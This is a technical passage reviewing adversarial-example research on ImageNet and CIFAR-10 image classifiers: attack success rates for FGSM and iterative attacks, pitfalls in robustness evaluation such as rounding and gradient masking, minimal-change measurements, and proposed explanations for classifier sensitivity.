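Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after a one-step least-likely-class attack with the loss after an iterative one, using a standard Inception-v3 and 1,000 random test images. The ratio averaged 19%, which is evidently the share of the iterative attack's loss that the single step reached. (They write that the step "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", but the ratio dropped to 7% on a network that was harder to approximate linearly, which fits a share reached better than a remaining gap.) The two attacks also changed the images in quite different directions. The cosine similarity between the changes,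 which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles, averaged 0.13, or an angle of more than 80 degrees.

Tramèr and colleagues also improved a one-step attack, with little extra computation, by moving the image a small random distance before computing the gradient and taking the step. With the same total perturbation budget, this did significantly better than FGSM, even on standard networks.

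Iterative attacks correct their direction at each step. Kurakin and colleagues observed that they make much finer changes than FGSM, leave the image recognisable even at larger ε, and don't always use the full ε.

### The images that the basic iterative attack left

The table's row for the basic iterative attack doesn't fit this account. The attack takes many small steps, yet it lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 25.9%, a success rate of about 67%, and a larger budget hardly helped. Later tests of the same attack on Inception-v3, usually under the name I-FGSM, report almost complete success, including those in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and the momentum paper by Dong and colleagues.

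| Test | ε | Steps | Step size | Images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 20 | 1 | All 50,000 | About 67% |
| Xie and colleagues | 15 | 18 or 19 | 1 | 5,000, all classified correctly beforehand | 99.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 10 | 1.6 | 1,000, all classified correctly beforehand | 100.0% |

The number and size of the steps can't explain the gap, because Xie and colleagues used the original rule for both, and Dong and colleagues did better with half as many steps.

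The choice of images is an unlikely explanation too. Both later teams kept only images that all seven networks in their study classified correctly, and such images should, if anything, be harder than average to make a network misclassify. In the 2016 test, a third of the images that the network had classified correctly survived the attack. That is far too many for a random sample of several thousand to miss, unless the selection removed nearly all of them.

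Perhaps the 2016 network was unusual. But the same thing happened on others. In transfer experiments with 1,000 images at ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues ran the basic iterative attack on two Inception-v3 networks trained from different starting weights, on a third with a different activation function, and on an Inception-v4. The error rates were 78%, 79%, 74% and 73%, so each network still classified between a fifth and just over a quarter of the images correctly. The pre-trained Inception-v3 in the physical-world paper behaved similarly. On separate samples of 102 images, it scored 28.4% at ε = 2, 12.7% at ε = 4, 26.5% at ε = 8 and 28.4% at ε = 16. (Samples this small are noisy, which may account for some of the dip at ε = 4.)

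FGSM also did less damage in the 2016 test than in the later ones. Its row in the first table implies a success rate of about 52% at ε = 16, while Xie and colleagues report 64.6% at ε = 15 and Dong and colleagues report 72.3% at ε = 16. The early and later results therefore differ for single-step attacks too, although the gap is largest for attacks with many steps.

The basic iterative attack failed to find changes that fool the network, even though such changes existed for nearly every image. The iterative least-likely-class attack, using the same budget, step size and number of steps, left only 0.7% of images correctly classified.

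At ε = 16, the basic iterative attack left 25.9% top-1 accuracy and 28.8% top-5 accuracy. When this attack moved the true class out of first place, it nearly always pushed that class out of the top five as well. The one-step least-likely-class attack left 29.5% top-1 accuracy but 57.2% top-5 accuracy, so the true class stayed in the top five much more often.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that a one-step attack should do worse than a stronger multi-step one, and that gradient masking may be the reason if it succeeds where the multi-step attack fails. The 2016 results show this pattern slightly. At ε = 4, a single step towards the least likely class left 27.2% of images correctly classified, slightly fewer than the 28.1% left by five steps of the basic attack. Above ε = 48, FGSM also lowered accuracy further than the basic attack did, though by then it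 was destroying the image content as well. This pattern doesn't prove gradient masking, and Kurakin and colleagues offer no cause for the floor. The remaining differences, such as the attack code and its numerical details, are untested.

The lowest figure at each budget is the one to quote. At ε = 16, the standard Inception-v3 had a robust accuracy of at most 0.7%. The 25.9% in the row above reflects a weakness in one attack.

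### Residual networks

The two later teams also attacked a 152-layer residual network, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and two successors of Inception-v3. All four networks in the table are standard models. The figures at ε = 15 are from Xie and colleagues, and those at ε = 16 are from Dong and colleagues. Both sets are success rates, so higher means more damage.

| Network | FGSM, ε = 15 | Iterative, ε = 15 | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative, ε = 16 |
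|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 64.6% | 99.9% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 49.6% | 99.9% | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 39.6% | 97.9% | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 75.2% | 99.1% | 72.9% | 98.6% |

Inception-ResNet-v2 seems far more robust than ResNet-152 under FGSM at ε = 15. Under the iterative attack, the difference almost disappears, and at ε = 16 it slightly reverses. A one-step attack mostly measures how well a linear function approximates each network's loss, which matters little to a determined attacker.

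Residual connections evidently don't protect a network at these budgets, and ResNet-50, with fewer layers and the same kind of shortcut, is unlikely to do much better. But ε = 15 is far above the budget at which accuracy collapses. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* reports results much closer to that point for ResNet-56, a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 92.6% on clean images and, at ε = 8, 21.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under BIM. For the median image, the smallest budget at which BIM succeeds is 0.002 on the 0–1 scale, or about half a grey level.

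So that network misclassifies half of its images before ε reaches 1, and a table starting at ε = 2 would omit the steepest drop in accuracy. CIFAR-10 results don't transfer directly to ImageNet, but a ResNet-50 input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which should help the attacker.

*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard covering more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack as its common test. AutoAttack would add little to these results, because ten ordinary gradient steps at ε = 16 already fooled a standard Inception-v3 on all 1,000 images.

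These measurements are still useful despite their age. A checkpoint's weights don't change after publication, so one that failed almost completely under a 2017 attack is no more robust today.

### Limiting the L2 norm instead

Dong and colleagues repeated their experiments with an L2 norm limit of 16√N, where N is the number of values in the input. Inception-v3's input has 268,203 values, so the limit is about 8,290 grey levels, or 32.5 on the 0–1 scale.

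The L2 limit is exactly the L2 norm of a change of 16 grey levels at every pixel value. Every change that satisfies the L∞ limit of 16 therefore satisfies the L2 limit too, and so do many others, such as a much larger change confined to one part of the image. Since the iterative attacks almost always succeed under the L∞ limit, near-total success must also be possible under the L2 limit.

Against a single network whose weights the attacker knows, the iterative L2 attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of images. Other attacks targeted ensembles, which combine the logits of several networks. Against the six ensembles that included Inception-v3, a single L2 step succeeded on 47.2% to 54.4% of images, and the iterative version succeeded on 99.0% to 99.8%. The gap between single-step and iterative attacks is about as wide as it was under L∞.

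*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* divides the L2 norm by √N to account for image size. Its fixed L2 budget for ImageNet is √0.001, or about 0.032 on the 0–1 scale. This is a root-mean-square change of 8 grey levels per value, half the earlier limit.

### Reading an accuracy-against-budget curve

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots accuracy as a continuous curve, which shows changes between budgets that a table of four budgets misses. It covers eight ImageNet models, including a standard Inception-v3, on 1,000 random validation images.

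The curve is based on the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. FGSM and BIM don't search for this value, so each was run repeatedly with different budgets to narrow it down. Each BIM trial used 20 steps of 0.15ε, which can move a pixel value by up to 3ε in total, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 2ε.

In an invented example with five images, the network misclassifies one before any attack. The attack first succeeds on the other four at perturbations of 0.3, 0.6, 1.5 and 5 grey levels.

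| Budget ε | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

A curve built this way can never rise. If FGSM fools the network on the last image at ε = 5 but overshoots at ε = 8, a test at a fixed budget of 8, as in the 2016 tables, would count the image as correct. The curve counts it as an error from ε = 5 onwards, which is fairer because an attacker with a budget of 8 can use only 5.

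The curve starts at the clean accuracy, which is 78.0% for Inception-v3 in this benchmark. It crosses 50% at a budget equal to the median threshold over all the images. For example, one adversarially trained network in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results had a median threshold of 0.030 under BIM, and its accuracy was 48.3% at the slightly larger budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

Accuracy at the largest values of ε shows whether the attack still works. At ε = 128, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, since no pixel value is more than 128 away from the middle of the range. The network then gives every image the same label, which is right for about one image in 1,000. True robust accuracy at that budget is therefore about 0.1% at most for any classifier, defended or not. The attack has stopped working if measured accuracy levels off well above zero, as it did for the basic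 iterative attack in 2016.

Two models' accuracy curves can also cross. In the benchmark, one defended CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than another at a budget of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38). The benchmark's researchers therefore strongly advise reporting whole curves. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reported them for 55 ImageNet models, both convolutional networks and transformers.

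The benchmark also plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries, with the budget fixed at ε = 16 for ImageNet. Its researchers consider a model that reaches zero accuracy after 100 steps more resistant than one that reaches it after 10, even though the worst case is the same. An attack on a standard Inception-v3 needs very few steps. Dong and colleagues found that the success rate at ε = 16 rose from 72.3% with one step to 100.0% with ten. Ten steps were enough against this undefended network, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* criticises the evaluation of one defence for using the same setting, ten steps of ε/10, because so few steps are unlikely to find the strongest adversarial examples.

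## How small a change is enough?

Ten gradient steps at ε = 16 fool a standard Inception-v3 on all 1,000 test images. This result doesn't show how small a change would have been enough, so attacks that search for the smallest change are more informative here. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Walking on the Edge* that once white-box attacks almost always succeed, evaluations typically compare them only by the size of the change.

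### A fraction of a grey level

In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) measured the smallest changes that fooled the Keras versions of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on 250 ImageNet images. They tested the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted class, and ran three gradient attacks for comparison. For each image, they squared the L2 norm of the change and divided it by the number of values in the input. The table gives the median over the images, and its square root in grey levels.

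| Attack | ResNet-50, squared change | In grey levels | Inception-v3, squared change | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.26 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 |
| DeepFool | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.07 |

The conversion depends on the scale, which the original table doesn't give. The FGSM and DeepFool figures come from Foolbox, a library of attacks. Foolbox divides every pixel value by the width of the permitted range before measuring a distance (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), so its distances are on the 0–1 scale. The Carlini–Wagner figures come from that attack's original code, and the attack's paper also uses the 0–1 scale.

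For DeepFool on ResNet-50, the mean squared change is 7.5 × 10⁻⁸. The square root is about 0.00027, and multiplying by 255 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.07 of a grey level, though individual values change by more or less than this. An attack that moves every value by 4 grey levels makes a change nearly 60 times as large.

FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so its root-mean-square change equals its largest change. For the median image, a quarter of a grey level in the right direction is enough to cause a misclassification, whereas a change in a random direction has to be orders of magnitude larger. The FGSM accuracies in the previous section started at ε = 2, about eight times this size. Foolbox also searches for the smallest step that works, which avoids the overshooting seen at fixed ε.

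Fooling networks for smaller images took much larger changes. The median DeepFool change was about 17 grey levels on MNIST and 0.6 on CIFAR-10, although those networks also had different architectures.

DeepFool found smaller changes than Carlini–Wagner on both ImageNet networks, with far less computation. On ResNet-50 it took about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, compared with 16,000 of each for Carlini–Wagner. Brendel and colleagues left the Carlini–Wagner settings at their defaults, which may not suit these networks. The size of the change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would fool the network. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change for each image.

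### Saving the image

Rounding to whole grey levels in an image file may erase changes this small. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that some papers on minimal changes don't mention whether their images were rounded.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 and FGSM raises it by 0.25. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 100 again. Every other value also rounds back to its original, so the saved file is identical to the original photograph. DeepFool changes some values more than others, so a few changes might survive rounding, but not many, because if more than 2% of the values moved by at least half a grey level, those values alone would push the root-mean-square change above 0.07.

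Truncation, by contrast, drops the decimals, so 100.25 becomes 100 and 99.75 becomes 99. FGSM's increases therefore vanish, while its decreases grow to a full grey level. Zhang and colleagues write that attacks which convert to whole values at the end typically truncate.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) warns that the difference between decimal and whole-number pixel values can make both targeted and untargeted attacks fail. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which is so vulnerable that the attack changes the image only very slightly. Rounding can then remove enough of that change for the network to classify the image correctly again.

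If rounding weakens the attack, Carlini and Wagner repair the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time until they restore it. This search never failed in their tests. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the gradient to decide whether each value rounds up or down. This preserves the direction of the attack but can enlarge the change. For instance, a quarter-level FGSM step would become a full level everywhere.

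The other remedy is to round during the search. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) proposes an attack called DDN. If the current image fools the network, DDN shrinks the allowed distance from the original by a fixed percentage. Otherwise, it enlarges the distance. DDN also rounds at the end of every step, so the next step can compensate for the effects of rounding. The paper reports changes comparable in L2 norm to Carlini–Wagner's in as few as 100 steps.

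Rounding also alters the length of the change, which interferes with attacks designed to control that length. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale each step until the rounded change has the intended length. They report smaller changes than DDN's on ImageNet, using 20 steps instead of 100.

The figure of 0.07 grey levels is still a fair estimate of how close the median photograph is to being misclassified. An attacker can use a change that small if they can feed decimal pixel values directly into the network, but if they have to save the image as a file, they must change at least one value by a full grey level.

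### One grey level on Inception-v3

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner attacked a pre-trained Inception-v3 on 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly. They measured the change to each image with the L2 norm, the L∞ norm, and L0, which is the number of pixels changed. L0 counts each changed pixel once, regardless of how much it changes or how many of its three colour channels change.

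The table gives the average change over the successful attacks. L2 is on the 0–1 scale and L∞ is in grey levels. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

| Norm | Attack | Any wrong class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 48 pixels | 410 pixels | 5,200 pixels |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 0.91 | not applicable | not applicable |
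| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 1.0 | 16 (2%) | none (0%) |
| L∞ | Iterative | 1.0 | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |

All three L∞ attacks tie at one grey level when any wrong class counts as success, probably because this is the smallest change an image file can store. FGSM's median of 0.25 grey levels in the other experiment, which did not require whole-number pixel values, fits this explanation.

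If the averages describe rounded images, nearly all of the 1,000 images must have needed a change of only one grey level, the smallest change possible. In that case, the network's 23.3% accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 2 greatly overstates its robustness.

Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of about 1.5 grey levels to reach a random target label and about 2.6 to reach the least likely one, so at least some images needed more than one level. These averages don't support their stronger claim that they can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a value by just one grey level, for example from 100 to 101 or from 101 to 100.

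The L2 results differ from those of Brendel and colleagues. An untargeted Carlini–Wagner change averaged 0.32 here, but the median in the later experiment works out at 0.14. A few difficult images can raise an average without moving the median much. The choice of targets may also matter. Carlini and Wagner describe trying 100 of the 1,000 classes at random to approximate the easiest target, which would usually miss the closest class. They also excluded images the network already misclassified, which would need no change, and the later paper mentions no such filter.

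The DeepFool results are harder to reconcile. The attack averaged 0.91 in the earlier experiment, nearly three times the Carlini–Wagner figure, but its median in the later one was about 0.12, slightly below Carlini–Wagner's. The two teams used different implementations, and Rauber and colleagues warn that implementations of the same attack often differ in many details, so neither table alone is enough to rank the two attacks.

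### A few pixels or many

The L0 attack first runs the L2 attack with every pixel available. It then freezes the pixel whose change contributes least and runs the L2 attack again on the rest, repeating this until the L2 attack fails. The L0 attack changed 48 pixels on average, about 0.05% of the image, to cause an untargeted error, and nearly 6% when the target was the least likely class.

L0 doesn't limit how visible those pixels are. The L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, limits the total without fixing the number of pixels, but it still favours concentrated changes. In the four-input cat-and-dog example, the smallest change under L1 that brings the score from 0.2 to zero is to lower only x₃, by 0.1, because x₃ has the largest weight. If the attacker can't change any input by more than 0.08, they can instead lower x₃ by 0.08 and raise x₂ by 0.04, which increases the total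 only from 0.1 to 0.12.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, applied such a cap to torchvision's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a series of patches. They took one validation image per class and tested each network on the ones it classified correctly, 766 for ResNet-50 and 800 for ViT-B/16.

The main L1 budget was 20 on the 0–1 scale, enough to turn 20 values from black to white or to move 5,100 values by one grey level. The three attacks were APGD-L1 (the L1 version of AutoAttack's APGD), SLIDE, which steps only along the largest gradient values, and FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest change. Each ran for 100 steps with no cap and with caps from 64 grey levels down to 2. The table shows the tightest cap at which each attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

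| Network | Attack | Success without a cap | Tightest cap (grey levels) | Success at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 89.0% | 4 | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 86.3% | 8 | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50 | FMN-L1 | 89.7% | 8 | 88.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 63.5% | 4 | 67.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | SLIDE | 71.1% | 8 | 68.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | FMN-L1 | 76.0% | 16 | 74.0% |

These attacks don't need large changes to individual values, although they make them when there is no cap. To check that the capped attacks weren't simply changing each image less in total, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attacks with the same total change on each image. For APGD-L1 on ResNet-50, the largest change to any one value had a median of about 117 grey levels without the cap and 4 with it.

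They also measured how widely the change was spread, using

effective support = (L1 norm)² / (L2 norm)²

If an attack changes k values by equal amounts, this measure equals k. The median was 215 values without the cap and about 1,770 with it, so even the capped change is concentrated on roughly 1% of ResNet-50's input values. The capped change also scored 68% lower on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, though people might still notice it.

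An attack with a smaller total budget can't spread its changes as widely across the image. When the L1 budget was reduced to 10, the cap that APGD-L1 needed on ResNet-50 rose from 4 grey levels to 16, although SLIDE's cap stayed at 8.

On ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded more often with the cap than without it, reaching 78.8% at a cap of 32. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed changes that would have succeeded. A similar gap on ResNet-50, at a cap of 64, narrowed from 4 points after one run on 700 images to 2 points after five runs. The uncapped success rates are therefore too low, which makes the 95% threshold easier to meet than it would be with a perfect search.

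The cap also has to apply during the search, much as rounding works better inside DDN's loop than after it. On a CIFAR-10 network, clipping a finished FMN-L1 change to 16 grey levels left a success rate of 3.8%. Applying the same cap throughout the search raised the rate by 88 points, because the attack could compensate by changing other pixels.

### When the rankings disagree

A smallest-change score and robust accuracy can rank two networks in opposite orders. In this invented example, each network classifies five images correctly. An image's threshold is the smallest L∞ change, in grey levels, that makes the network misclassify it.

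| Network | Thresholds | Median | Mean | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 | Accuracy at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 100% | 0% |

Network B's median threshold is three times A's, but at ε = 4 B classifies no images correctly, while A still classifies two. The median depends only on the middle image, so A's wouldn't change if its two most robust images had thresholds of 60 and 70. Robust accuracy at ε = 4 doesn't reflect how far below 4 the other thresholds are. A also has the higher mean, but only because of its two most robust images.

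Which network appears more fragile depends on how the smallest changes found by DeepFool are measured. The median change per value was 0.06 of a grey level for Inception-v3 and 0.07 for ResNet-50, which makes Inception-v3 appear more fragile. But Inception-v3's input has about 1.8 times as many values, and the L2 norm isn't adjusted for input size. By that measure, the median was 0.118 for Inception-v3 and 0.106 for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 appears more fragile. With only 250 images, neither difference is large enough to settle which network is easier to fool.

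## Why are these classifiers so sensitive?

A change of only a fraction of a grey level can make these classifiers mislabel the median photograph, yet random changes of that size almost never do. Any explanation has to account for both facts. Researchers have proposed several, and most of them can be true at once.

### Small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the networks' largely linear behaviour. Take a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, and a linear score in which every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker moves each value by one grey level (1/255 on the 0–1 scale) in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term then raises the score, and the total rise is

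150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If coin flips decide the directions instead, most of the terms cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random signs is √n, so the score typically moves by

√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The ratio between the two is √150,528, or about 388. It depends only on the number of values, not on ε or the size of the weights. (Unequal weights lower it somewhat, to about 310 if they follow a bell curve.)

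For a small enough change of up to ε per pixel value, a deep network's loss can rise by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, even though the network isn't linear. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how large that sum should be. Before training, software normally gives a neuron with d inputs random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. If a neuron takes every pixel value as input, the absolute values of its weights add up to about d × 1/√d = √d. Changing every pixel value by one grey level can therefore shift the neuron's weighted sum by about √d/255, which is 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.5 for ResNet-50's input. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected growth in proportion to d because they didn't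 allow for the weights getting smaller as d increases.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d rule for a wide class of untrained networks, including convolutional ones, however the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual networks like ResNet-50, and it assumes random weights, which training changes. So they also enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks of nearly identical structure at each size. After ordinary training, the gradient sum still grew with √d and the networks became more vulnerable, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

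This experiment also provides the best argument against blaming dimension. The enlarged images hold no new information. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would recover the original small image, and an attacker who can move each pixel by ε can't move the average by more than ε. So a network could be as robust on the enlarged images as on the originals, but ordinary training didn't find such a network. Adversarial training came much closer. With stronger adversarial training, the growth with √d slowed and eventually vanished, although clean accuracy began to suffer at about the same point. On real high-resolution ImageNet photographs, grouped into 12 classes, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies.

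Comparing Inception-v3 with ResNet-50 gives a rough check on the effect of input size. Inception-v3 has a larger input, so its gradient sum should be about a third larger and the smallest L∞ change that fools it about a quarter smaller. But in Brendel and colleagues' measurements, the median FGSM change was almost the same for both networks. The architectures differ in many other ways, but input size clearly doesn't determine which network is more fragile.

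### Random changes against worst-case ones

The factor of 388 comes from a made-up linear score. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared random and adversarial changes on two real, pre-trained networks, ResNet-50 and the older convolutional network VGG19, using 20,480 ImageNet validation images. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient once, moved the image along it, and recorded the shortest change that caused an error. They then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long, measured by the L2 norm.

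| | ResNet-50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Correctly classified images that the gradient attack turned | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of those, images that any of the 2,000 random changes turned | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Random changes one, two or five times as long as the adversarial one caused virtually no errors.

A flat decision boundary would make random errors even rarer. Sutton and colleagues proved that if such a boundary passes at distance ε from an image with n values, a random change of length up to δ crosses it with a probability of at most

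½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For δ = 10ε and n = 150,528, this probability is about 10⁻³²⁹, and making 2,000 attempts hardly helps. It is therefore surprising that random changes caused errors on as many as 2.5% of the images. The attack probably overestimated ε, since it searched along a single gradient direction. Its "small" changes, which altered no value by more than 0.1 (about 25 grey levels), were enough for 93.3% of images on ResNet-50, but they were large compared with those of better attacks. For 2,000 random attempts to produce one error on average, a flat boundary would have to be about twelve times closer than the attack found. A curved boundary could also explain the errors.

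Random changes worked better on small images. On networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes, random changes ten times as long changed the predicted class of about 41% of the vulnerable test images. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so a larger part of a random change points towards the boundary by chance. These were different networks with an easier task, so input size may not be the only reason.

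A tester who adds a little random noise to photographs and sees no errors has learned almost nothing about adversarial examples, though testing with larger noise is more informative.

### Errors under noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value, and its standard deviation, σ, sets its strength. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising given how often a network fails under such noise.

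Their argument starts with a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many values the image has. If noise causes an error with probability μ, the boundary must be at distance

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away. But the noise as a whole has length σ√n, which is 388σ for ResNet-50's input. Noise that fools the network once in a hundred tries is thus about 388/2.33 ≈ 167 times as long as the shortest adversarial change.

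For the median DeepFool change on ResNet-50, this gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 × 167, or about 12 grey levels. Such noise is visible as grain, and it would not be surprising if it caused an occasional mistake. This also explains why Sutton and colleagues saw so few random errors, since their random changes were only ten times as long as the adversarial ones.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they measured the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 (about 20 grey levels) caused a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of tries. The formula predicts such an error at an L2 distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found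 one at 0.189.

The same panda also shows that a good match for one wrong class is weak evidence of a good match for the closest one, which limits the method. An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at a distance of only 0.024. If that boundary were flat too, 38% of the noisy panda images would land beyond it.

Errors in noise are certainly common. The standard Inception-v3 in this study classified 75.9% of clean validation images correctly, but averaged 40.3% across five strengths of Gaussian noise. Another Inception-v3, trained on noisy images, averaged 67.5% in noise, and its clean accuracy was only slightly lower, at 74.2%. It was also moderately more robust to adversarial changes, as the argument predicts. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, however, training with large random noise hardly reduced vulnerability and lowered accuracy a lot.

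The noise-trained Inception-v3 was also fragile under JPEG compression. At the strongest noise level, it classified 57% of images correctly, but only 10% after the same noisy images were compressed. No attacker chose the compression artefacts, and people can barely see them.

The link between noise and attacks has at least one clear exception. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L∞ changes far better than an ordinary network, yet under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it scored 78.2% against the ordinary network's 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network's strongly non-linear behaviour, since it appears to have learned to round pixels towards black or white.

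The larger gap in this explanation is that it doesn't account for the errors in noise. It usefully shows that, given those errors, the distance to the nearest one is unsurprising. But it doesn't explain why a network that recognises a panda fails to recognise it in moderate noise when a person still can.

### Patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that classifiers are sensitive because images contain patterns that predict the class well but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn these patterns along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

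Their definitions use two classes, with y = +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the class on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

- useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- robustly useful: the average of [min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] is above zero

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature.

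An invented example, loosely based on their mathematical model, shows what training does with one. Suppose an image consists of two values. Value A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Value B averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. B is much fainter but predicts the class better, because its classes overlap less. The most accurate linear classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 400. Now suppose an attacker can change each value by up to 0.02.

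| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses A only | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Uses A and B with the best weights | 98.7% | 9% |

Ordinary training uses only the clean column, so it selects the second classifier. An attacker can easily reverse B, even though the training worked correctly and B isn't a quirk of a small sample.

To show that real images contain patterns like B, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs with apparently wrong labels:

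1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick a class, say "cat".
2. Run a targeted attack on a standard network, changing the photograph slightly until the network's answer is "cat".
3. Label the result "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the changes were just noise, the new network should learn nothing that helps it recognize real cats. The table gives its accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

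| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog is relabeled "cat", the visible dog predicts the label perfectly during training. A network that relied on it would then classify every real dog as a cat and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have relied heavily on the changes that people can't see.

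In the reverse experiment, the team used an adversarially trained network to build a training set that contained, as nearly as they could manage, only the features this network used. Ordinary training on that set produced a classifier with substantial robustness. When they built the set with a standard network instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so at least part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

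Critics have mostly accepted the experiment and argued about what it proves. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled images, enough for a network to get some test accuracy from the leak alone. The effect was small, and it can't explain the result with fixed relabelling, where visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples.

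*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on that concession and separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. A defender who removed non-robust features from the data would still be left with the bugs.

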